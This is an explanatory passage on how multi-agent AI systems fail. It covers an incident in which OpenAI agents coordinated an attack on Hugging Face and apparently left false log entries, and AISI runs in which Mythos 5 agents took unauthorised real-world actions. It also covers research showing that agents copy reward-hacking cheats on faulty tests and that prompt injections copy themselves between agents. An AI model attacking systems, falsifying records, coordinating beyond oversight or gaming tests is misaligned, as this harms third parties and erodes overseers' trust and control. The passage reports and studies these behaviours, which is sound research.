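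The accounts also conflict over the agents' records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries, all apparently small tests, in about 7% of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs, but neither account explains the discrepancy.

OpenAI calls the incident the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", which may be a fair description of the attack but not of the boards. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up improvised boards since at least May, and OpenAI's chronology shows agents doing so before and after the clean-up in July.

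### Mythos 5 agents in separate test runs

A smaller case shows that this kind of cooperation isn't limited to OpenAI's models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models in an evaluation that it halted on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts and materials, and agents in other runs found and used them.

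AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they could leave messages without breaking out of anything. It had also misconfigured some of the instructions, which led agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within its limits. That resembles the impossible tasks at OpenAI, but some agents acted the same way when they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world.

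AISI reports nothing like OpenAI's coordinators or recruiters. Anderson considers the coordination in this case less serious, but finds the case useful for working out the cause. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models as subagents too, which would fit OpenAI's explanation. If it doesn't, agents may be learning to seek each other out because it helps them finish hard tasks, and he would find that more worrying.

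## When does adding agents help, and how do errors pass from one to the next?

Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and the investigators believe they got further than one agent could have. But they also spent days on a project based on a mistake. A developer who delegates an ordinary task faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. Several agents can work at the same time and check each other's results, but every handover between them adds another chance for something to go wrong.

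### The arithmetic of a long job

Suppose a job has ten steps, each depending on the one before, and the agents get each step right 95% of the time. The job succeeds only if all ten steps do:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Agents that are right 19 times out of 20 therefore fail at four jobs in ten. Now suppose that a check after each step catches 80% of errors and that the repair always works. Only a fifth of the errors survive, so the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%:

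0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

More generally, if e is the error rate per step, c the share of errors the check catches, r the share of those that the repair fixes and n the number of steps:

Chance of success = (1 − e × (1 − c × r))ⁿ

| Ten steps, each 95% reliable | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No checks | 60% |
| Checks catch 80% of errors, every repair works | 90% |
| Checks catch 80% of errors, half the repairs work | 74% |
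| Checks catch 40% of errors, every repair works | 74% |
| One check at the end catches 80% of bad results, and the agents then redo the whole job once | 79% |

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that any surviving error ruins the job, that checks never reject good work, and that errors in different steps are independent. Real jobs break all of these assumptions, sometimes with better results than the formula predicts. This happens when an agent's mistakes cluster in a few difficult jobs. In the extreme case, an agent that gets every step wrong in 5% of jobs and no steps wrong in the rest succeeds 95% of the time.

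Checks often work less well than the formula predicts, because a checker that runs on the same model as the worker may miss the same mistakes. Early errors also tend to cause later ones. These later errors don't change the 60%, since the first error has already made the job fail, but they make the failure more damaging and harder to repair.

Each handover between agents is another step that can fail. Splitting a ten-step task among ten agents, with one step each, adds nine handovers that a single agent wouldn't need. If each handover preserves everything that matters 98% of the time, the task's chance of success falls from 60% to 50%.

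Agents working in parallel have better odds of success. Suppose three agents attempt the same problem and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If there is also a reliable test for correct answers, only one agent needs to be right, and the chance that at least one is right is about 99%.

### How an error grows at a handover

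Sometimes an error can arise even though no agent says anything false. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues of the Gradient Institute give an invented example in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). During a power cut, an agent that manages the grid tells an agent that writes public announcements that a substation is "stable". The grid agent means that the substation is out of immediate danger but still too fragile for a full load. The second agent takes "stable" to mean "fixed" and tells residents to use power as usual, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout. As with the traveller's noon deadline, the sender left out a detail that the receiver needed.

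*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a supervising agent told a phone agent to log in to an app with an email address. The phone agent had read in the app's documentation that the username was a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway. When the login failed, it reported that the details were incorrect and asked for the right ones, without mentioning what it had read. The supervisor didn't ask what format the username required, and the task failed after repeated attempts.

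Doubts can also disappear as agents pass information along. An agent might write that a hotel "seems to" allow early check-in, and a one-line summary might then leave out the "seems to". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

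A check can fail to stop such errors if it tests only the form of the work. Cemri and colleagues examined a chess program written by ChatDev, a system in which agents play the roles in a software company. The program passed every review but accepted illegal moves, because the reviewing agent checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments, but not whether it followed the rules of chess. In the formula, c was high for errors such as code that didn't compile, but close to zero for violations of the rules of chess.

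The damage is greatest when other agents act on a wrong result. In another of Reid and colleagues' invented examples, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent places rush orders for ten times the material needed, a planning agent reorganises the factory, and a logistics agent books a fleet of trucks. The planning agent sees both the forecast and the confirmed orders, which look like two separate pieces of evidence for high demand even though the orders were based on the forecast. Correcting the forecast wouldn't cancel the orders or the trucks.

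### Fourteen ways for a team to fail

Invented examples can show how errors spread, but not how often. Cemri and colleagues recorded real failures by running seven publicly available multi-agent systems, using GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, on tasks such as programming, mathematics and operating apps. Six of the systems had failure rates between 41% and 87%, but these rates can't be used to rank the systems because their tasks differed too much.

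The records, or traces, contained everything the agents had written and done, and averaged more than 15,000 lines each. Six experts read more than 150 traces from five of the systems. They worked without a preset list of failures, describing what had gone wrong and then grouping similar descriptions.

Three of the experts then labelled the same five traces separately to test whether the definitions were clear. Their agreement was poor, at 0.24 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After rewriting the definitions, they scored 0.92 and then 0.84 on new traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest of the collection. Its agreement with the experts was 0.77, and it missed about 23% of the failures they had marked.

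The result was a list of 14 failure types in three categories. These are the shares from the April 2025 version of the paper, which covers just over 200 traces:

| Category | Share of failures | Most common types |
|---|---|---|
| System design and instructions | 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), departing from the task's requirements (11.0%), not knowing when to stop (9.8%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.9% | Doing something other than what the agent had reasoned it should do (14.0%), failing to ask for clarification (11.7%), drifting off the task (7.2%) |
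| Checking the work | 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), little or no checking (6.8%), wrong checking (6.7%) |

A later version, with more than 1,600 traces, gives similar shares of about 44%, 32% and 24%.

The second category covers more than failures of communication between agents. Its largest item, acting against one's own reasoning, can happen to an agent working alone. Withholding information and ignoring another agent's input, the two types that most obviously need a second agent, together made up less than 2% of failures. The labels may undercount these two types, since Cemri and colleagues note that missing information can look the same whether an agent withheld it, ignored it or lost it from a long context. The collection has no traces of single agents doing the same tasks, so it can't show how many of these failures a single agent would have avoided.

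The researchers then changed ChatDev's design while keeping the same model. Clearer roles raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points. An extra check of whether the program met the user's overall aim raised it by 15.6 points. ChatDev still failed often after both changes, because it had originally solved at most a third of its tasks, which included simple games such as noughts and crosses.

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same list to newer models, labelling 310 attempts to diagnose faults in company computer systems.

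| Model | Share of correct answers found | Failure types per failed run | Runs in which the agent lost earlier context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.5% | 2.6 | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.4% | 5.3 | 24% |

Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, failed in fewer ways at once and never lost its earlier context. With the weaker models, a small mismatch between reasoning and action often led to a series of further errors. Gemini 3 Flash still tended to declare success without enough evidence, and checking errors were 52% more common in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Some errors were harmless. Kimi K2 repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs, often with good reason, just as an engineer looks at the same reading several times to see whether a repair has worked.

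Each of these runs used a single agent with tools, so they can't show whether newer models have become better at handovers. They also show that incorrect checking and runaway errors can happen without a team of agents.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Whether a team beats one agent is a question for a controlled comparison, and the largest is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared a single agent with four designs:

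- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- Centralised teams have an orchestrator that assigns work to subagents and checks what they return.
- Decentralised teams consist of peers who debate until they reach a decision.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator and also let subagents talk to each other.

They tested these designs with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the designs had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so a single agent could reason for longer than any one member of a team. Earlier comparisons had often given teams more computing, which made it hard to tell whether cooperation or the extra computing had helped.

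| Task | One agent's score | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +80.8% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | −35% to +9.2% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −11% to +5.6% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% to −2.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | −19.2% (centralised), +1.7% (independent) |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

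The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3%, but the results differed between financial analysis and Minecraft. The traces help explain this difference.

A financial question divides easily into separate tasks. One subagent can read the news while another studies a company's official filings and a third looks at its operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. A single agent had to do these tasks one after another and ran out of budget before it had looked deeply at any of them. Centralised teams raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%.

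Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three short steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks into place and press "craft". The teams gave one agent the recipe and had another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the agent that did the crafting was necessary, and the others used up the budget on messages.

Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This is their best-supported statistical result, but it has exceptions. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent at office work, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams did worse than a single agent at command-line work, where it scored only 34.4%. The Minecraft task was both sequential and above the 45% line, so either could explain the teams' lower scores, and six sets of tasks are too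 few to fully separate the two causes. The researchers used only 20 tasks each for software repair and command-line work, so individual scores in those sets are uncertain by around 20 percentage points.

### How far did each design amplify errors?

Kim and colleagues report that errors were amplified 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised teams. They estimated these figures from the text of the traces, to measure how much extra work came from failures of coordination, so the figures don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. By a separate measure, teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent did.

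The last column below gives that ratio, calculated from the paper's average success rates. It is close to 1 for three of the designs.

| Design | Success rate | Turns per task | Amplification estimated from traces | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
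| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

The amplification estimate didn't significantly predict performance on its own once the researchers controlled for other differences between designs. The table supports the weaker claim that teams in which some agent compares the answers do better than teams in which none does. The independent agents also had an unusually poor way of combining their work, and a simple vote might have closed some of the gap.

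A single agent needed about seven turns per task, while a hybrid team needed 44. With the average budget of 4,800 tokens, that leaves roughly 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. The researchers' formula predicts about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

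### Support and disagreement in 2026

Later work mostly agrees that a team of agents is worth using only if its benefits justify the extra resources, although none of the four papers below repeats the experiment. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why teams on a fixed budget sometimes improve and sometimes collapse. Its supporting data comes from Kim and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

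*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tests whether one agent can pick from a library of skills instead of handing work to specialists. The single agent came close to a team's performance while using far fewer tokens and causing less delay. It stopped working well once the library grew past a certain size, mainly because it confused similar skills. Organising the skills into groups helped. Specialist agents may therefore be worth having when a single agent would have to choose among too many similar skills.

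*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (October 2026) pointed out that researchers had worked out these principles by studying agents without users. It tested agents that serve users and concluded that anyone proposing a multi-agent design should have to show that it helps.

The best team size is less settled. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), a November study of agents building web applications, found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, twice Kim and colleagues' limit. The two results don't necessarily conflict. The study measured tokens per agent, and total token use kept rising as the team grew. A team of eight can use fewer tokens per agent than a team of four without producing a better application.

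### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents. In August 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, a security research group, published experiments with much larger teams in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*. Every agent ran on a Claude model, so the results may not hold for other companies' models or for mixed groups.

One experiment used a task that is easy to divide: finding security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The researchers started 45 agents with identical instructions. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer, and all of them could post on a shared forum. They reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, the researchers also ran agents in the usual way, where each agent was assigned a particular section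 of code and had no contact with the others.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while the separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million. The swarm found 9.9 flaws per million tokens and the separate agents found 3.2, which looks like a threefold advantage for cooperation.

But the comparison isn't fair, because the researchers had told the separate agents to search only each project's core code. The swarm could search anywhere, and about half of the flaws it found were outside the core. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable when only flaws in the core are counted. Half of the swarm's 266 flaws would still be about five per million tokens, so it may have kept a small lead, but these figures are too rough to be sure.

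The experiment also doesn't show how much the agents gained from talking to one another and how much from choosing where to look. Separating the two would have required a comparison group of 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum. The swarm's agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and Anthropic predicts that this sort of cooperation will eventually beat uncoordinated searching.

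For now, the two methods seem to work best together. The separate agents found 21 flaws, nine of which the swarm missed. A missed flaw did no further harm because no agent's work depended on another agent finding it.

### Swarms building a game

Software development is harder to divide, because one agent's change can break another's code. The same team asked swarms of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable on the web. Each swarm had 12 hours, a forum and a shared code repository. Some swarms received only a general instruction to form teams. Others got a list of roles, such as programming and play-testing, or a "CEO" agent that assigned the work.

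The researchers measured the share of pull requests that agents merged. A pull request is a proposal to add changes to the main version of the code, and if two proposals conflict, someone has to reconcile them before both can be merged. The researchers also measured code sharing, the proportion of the code in an agent's files that other agents had written. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in its only file would score 0.1.

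| Model | Pull requests merged | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, with a steep fall as swarms grew | Agents changed the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very low, with agents keeping mainly to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

In swarms of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they closed few of them and often abandoned changes that conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview swarms avoided these conflicts by dividing the files among their agents. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly worked on the same files and still merged most of their changes.

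Anthropic regards the second approach as hardly working together at all. That may be too harsh, since human programmers also divide up code to stay out of each other's way. The quality of the games doesn't settle which approach was better, because all of them were bad. They ran at the wrong speed for people, had baffling interfaces and were very hard to learn. A high merge rate shows only that agents got their changes accepted. Giving a swarm assigned roles or a CEO made little difference, so copying a company's organisation chart isn't enough to make a swarm productive.

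### Will stronger models remove these failures?

A better model that raises the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% helps a ten-step job as much as the checks did. But people then tend to give agents longer jobs, and a 50-step job at 99% per step has the same 60% chance of success as a ten-step job at 95%.

Stronger models are also harder to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to choose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The agent wasn't told that reports might be false, but it could notice when they contradicted each other. As the lies became more frequent, Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

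A test of how well agents pool information gave a similar result. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and those favouring the right one were split among them. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models between 17% and 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so a developer who can fit all the facts into one agent's context would do better not to divide them.

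Other results suggest that working well with other agents is partly separate from individual ability. Mythos Preview found 266 security flaws and Opus 4.8 found 41, but in the game swarms Mythos Preview avoided shared files much as Opus 4.8 did. In Kim and colleagues' tests, a stronger model didn't make larger teams worthwhile. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, while debating teams of the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

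Cemri and colleagues conjectured in 2025 that better models alone would not be enough, because organisations of capable people also fail when they are badly designed. Their experiments with ChatDev showed that a better design helps when the model stays the same. They didn't test whether a better model would have helped more, but progress since then suggests it often would. Merge conflicts and lost context have become much rarer with some newer models.

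As agents improve, the failures most likely to remain are those in which an agent never receives the information it needs. A stronger booking agent might think to ask when the traveller has to be in Lisbon, but if it didn't, it wouldn't know about the wedding, however good it was at finding flights.

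## Why do many agents make the same mistake or copy one another's bad behaviour?

Agents can make the same mistake even when none of them depends on another's work. Suppose a thousand travellers' assistants all book the same late flight to Lisbon. They may run on the same model and have read the same timetable, so each made the same choice on its own. They may have discussed the options and settled on the one most of them already favoured. Or one assistant may have booked the flight and the rest copied it.

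Stopping the assistants from communicating would prevent the discussion and the copying, but assistants that make similar choices because of their similar design would still do so.

### Agents that choose alike

Anthropic points out that agents differ only in their model, the software around it and their context. When all three are similar, agents tend to act alike even if they have a huge range of options. In an early version of the company's game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a new branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the researchers asked a swarm to build impressive things, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could talk to one another.

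Repeating a title does no harm, but acting alike has worse consequences when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

Asking more often is a sensible tactic for a single agent, but it fails when every agent adopts it. People overuse shared resources too, so the agents' similarity can't be the whole explanation. But some people in a human crowd would probably have waited or given up, whereas these agents all found the same tactic at about the same time. Anthropic didn't report a run with a mixture of models, so it's unclear how much a more varied group would have reduced the number of requests.

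### How shared mistakes defeat redundancy

A common protection against error is to have several agents check the same thing and take a majority vote. Suppose three agents each review a contract, and each gives the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only when two or all three of them err:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

The vote cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that half the time all three share one judgement, perhaps because the same ambiguous clause misleads them in the same way, and that they judge independently the rest of the time:

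0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.028 = 0.064

The majority is now wrong 6.4% of the time. If the agents always share one judgement, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third checkers add cost without improving accuracy.

| How often the checkers share one judgement | Wrong majority, three checkers | Wrong majority, nine checkers | Error rate when three checkers all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.8% | 0.09% | 0.14% |
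| Half the time | 6.4% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| Always | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Adding six more independent checkers makes a wrong majority about thirty times rarer. If the checkers share a judgement half the time, adding six reduces the chance of a wrong majority only from 6.4% to 5.0%. Agreement is also weaker evidence in that case, because a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in 17 cases, compared with about once in 730 when the checkers are independent.

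### Would a mixture of models fail together less often?

Anthropic's agents all ran on Claude models, often with identical instructions. Real populations of agents mix models, owners and contexts, and Anthropic expects their behaviour to vary more. This is a reasonable objection to its experiments, and several studies have tested part of it by measuring how often different companies' models make the same errors.

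*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. Models from the same company made slightly more similar errors, but accuracy was a stronger predictor, with more accurate models making more similar errors. Using the best model from each of three companies may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

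The effect on voting can be large. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The study converts the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of models:

Effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

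Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to only 2.18 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and when they were unanimous they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, while its best member alone scored 71.8%.

These sentences were unusually hard to judge, and people often disagreed about them, so some of the answers counted as model errors may have been defensible readings. But Kohli also found about two effective votes on a different task, which was to choose the better of two responses.

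In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems (5.2%), so no vote or other method of choosing among their answers could have got those right. This was more than twice the rate expected from the correlations between pairs of models, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Flaws in the questions may also explain some shared failures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that such flaws accounted for some of the agreement among its 37 models on questions they all got wrong.

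Mixing models does help somewhat. Chen found that when models were equally good, a varied group did better than one whose members tended to make the same errors. However, a more varied group isn't much safer if its members are less accurate. For two checkers that each accept a false claim with probability p, and whose errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept it is:

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

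Suppose two checkers each accept 20% of false claims. Reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but improving each checker so that it accepts only 15% of false claims lowers that share to 6.8%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, also found a lower correlation between models from different families than between models from the same one. They tested 15 open models, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. But shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second way of reading the activity it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to test particular pairs than to assume that models from different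 companies will make different mistakes.

These studies answer the objection for agents that check the same thing, because each study gave all its models the same questions, as happens when several agents review one contract. They provide much less evidence about a thousand assistants with different owners, memories and instructions. Those differences might have spread out the requests in Anthropic's queue, for example, even if every assistant ran on the same model.

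### Settling on what the group already believes

Agents that start with different views can end up agreeing because each gives way to the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. In a typical test, each of 50 agents held one of two opinions. The researchers repeatedly picked an agent at random, told it the opinions of all the others and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

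A single formula described nearly all the results. If m is the share of the group that supports opinion A minus the share that supports B, the chance that an agent chooses A is:

½ × (1 + tanh[β × (m + h)])

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures its own leaning towards A. In an invented example with β = 2 and h = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. If 45 of the 50 agents support B, m is −0.8 and the agent chooses A only 8% of the time. The group then tends to settle at about 94% for B, although it would have moved towards A if it had started evenly divided.

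Real models sometimes got stuck in this way. When groups of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, began evenly divided, they settled on classifying people by gender self-identification. When 90% of the agents began in favour of classifying by biological sex, almost every group kept that view. But groups of the same model always came to favour renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the initial split, and groups of Llama 3.1 8B didn't get stuck on the gender question. The researchers estimated that groups of a Gemini model could get stuck on about 60% of the opinion pairs, and groups of a ChatGPT model on about 30%.

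The paper's term for this, "collective misalignment", sounds more alarming than it is. It means only that a group holds the opposite view to the one it would normally reach, and neither view has to be harmful. The paper also warns that small numbers of hostile agents could permanently change a group's view. But its main example used 35 agents that never changed their minds, which is a lot for a group of 50. The group kept their view after they left. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

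Discussion can also entrench a wrong answer when the agents have facts to exchange. Anthropic tested how well groups pool information with what psychologists call a hidden-profile task. Suppose four agents are hiring, and all know about Anna's excellent references. Each also knows a different strength of Ben's, and together these strengths make him the better candidate. At first, they all prefer Anna. To choose Ben, each has to realise that its own fact matters, and the others have to take it seriously. In the test, only Mythos 5 groups usually managed this.

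Human groups have the same weakness. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of many experiments in which people spent much more time on facts they all knew than on facts only one of them had. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) adapted such experiments into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for AI agents. According to *Consilience*, groups built from 15 models persistently failed to combine their information, and larger models weren't reliably better. Anthropic, however, found that stronger models performed better, perhaps because it tested later models.

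### Why one adjustment of trust can't fix both problems

Anthropic tested the opposite weakness, trusting too readily, in a route-choosing task where one of four scouts sometimes lied to the agent. The best strategy was to ignore a scout once two others had contradicted it, and newer models came closer to this than older ones.

Making agents more sceptical would help with the scouts but hurt the hiring group. Suppose a developer could set how much weight an agent gives to a claim that only one other agent makes. A low setting would help the agent reject the scout's lie, which comes from a single source and conflicts with the rest. But it would also make the hiring group discount Ben's strengths, because only one agent mentions each of them. A high setting would help Ben but leave the agent open to the lying scout.

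The agent therefore has to judge each claim by its circumstances. It helps to check whether the claim contradicts what others report, as the scout's lie about the road does, or only the conclusion they have reached, as the new fact about Ben does. The agent can also consider the source's record and interests. Anthropic notes that courts discount testimony from people with something to gain but protect a lone witness, and that agents don't yet have similar institutions.

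### Copying a cheat

OpenAI's agents sometimes cited their peers' example when they joined the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody could tell how many would have attacked anyway. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a simpler kind of misconduct, reward hacking, under controlled conditions. Reward hacking means getting a high score by a route that the task's author did not intend. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments, recording the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent.

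Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test. If the right answer was 7, for example, the test might check for 8, so every correct program would fail. An agent could submit a correct program, stop and report the fault, or cheat by making its program return 8 in that one case, which the instructions explicitly forbade. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. An automatic check labelled each submission "accepted" or "rejected" depending on whether it passed the tests. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated even though the record was still empty. A further experiment traced this to a sentence in the instructions that told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents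 who had an empty record but weren't given the sentence.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Agents copied a cheat far more often when it was labelled "accepted", but most still copied one labelled "rejected". Copying fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats (34%) cheated.

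Vaid suggests two explanations. The label may act as permission, which would explain why "accepted" has such a strong effect. The record also shows agents how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest program can pass. That code is there even when the cheat was rejected. The explanations are compatible, and the results support both.

The cheating habit carried over to a new problem if the agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively. This fits the evidence from Moltbook, where agents reacted to text in front of them but showed little lasting change.

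### From one cheater to a network of 256

Vaid tested how far cheating could spread by building 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see unlabelled code from six neighbours' previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

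How far the cheating spread depended heavily on the task. In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although those networks also contained a planted cheater.

### What the experiments show about cause

The best evidence of cause comes from the experiments in which Vaid planted a record and changed one thing in it, such as a label. The model, problems and cheat stayed the same, so the change in the record is the only likely reason the behaviour differed.

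The 94% and 4% figures are less clear-cut, because they appear to come from teams whose members produced the cheats themselves. Some problems may have been easier to cheat on, which would have led both to more cheats in the record and to more cheating by those who read it. The cheating rate was only 4% with an honest record, compared with 33% with an empty one. Honest examples may have discouraged cheating, but the teams with honest records may also have had less tempting problems. In a controlled version, Vaid planted either one accepted cheat or none. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, one cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96%. That roughly doubled the rate, which is a large effect but much smaller than the more than twentyfold difference between 4% and 94%. The rate also rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

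The comparison of 44% with 2% in the networks has a similar weakness. Vaid chose where to place the first cheater, but not which agents later had cheating neighbours. Some agents may also have cheated for reasons other than copying. In a separate experiment where agents saw no cheating, 14% cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record.

Every task was a programming problem that an honest agent couldn't fully pass, so the percentages don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary work. They also vary greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite ranking with other model versions and other cheats. Claude Opus 4.7 often copied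 the cheats, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. These results don't justify concluding that one company's models are immune.

Hu and colleagues also found that cheats spread between different models, including from small open ones to much stronger commercial ones. Having a second agent review the code let fewer cheats through, but the reviewers sometimes rejected honest solutions.

### Instructions and ideas that spread

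An agent can pass on instructions as well as a way of working. Lee and Tiwari described an early form of this in 2024 under the name "prompt infection". As *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, an attacker plants instructions that tell the agent reading them to include the same instructions in its messages to others. This prompt injection copies itself from agent to agent, much like a computer virus.

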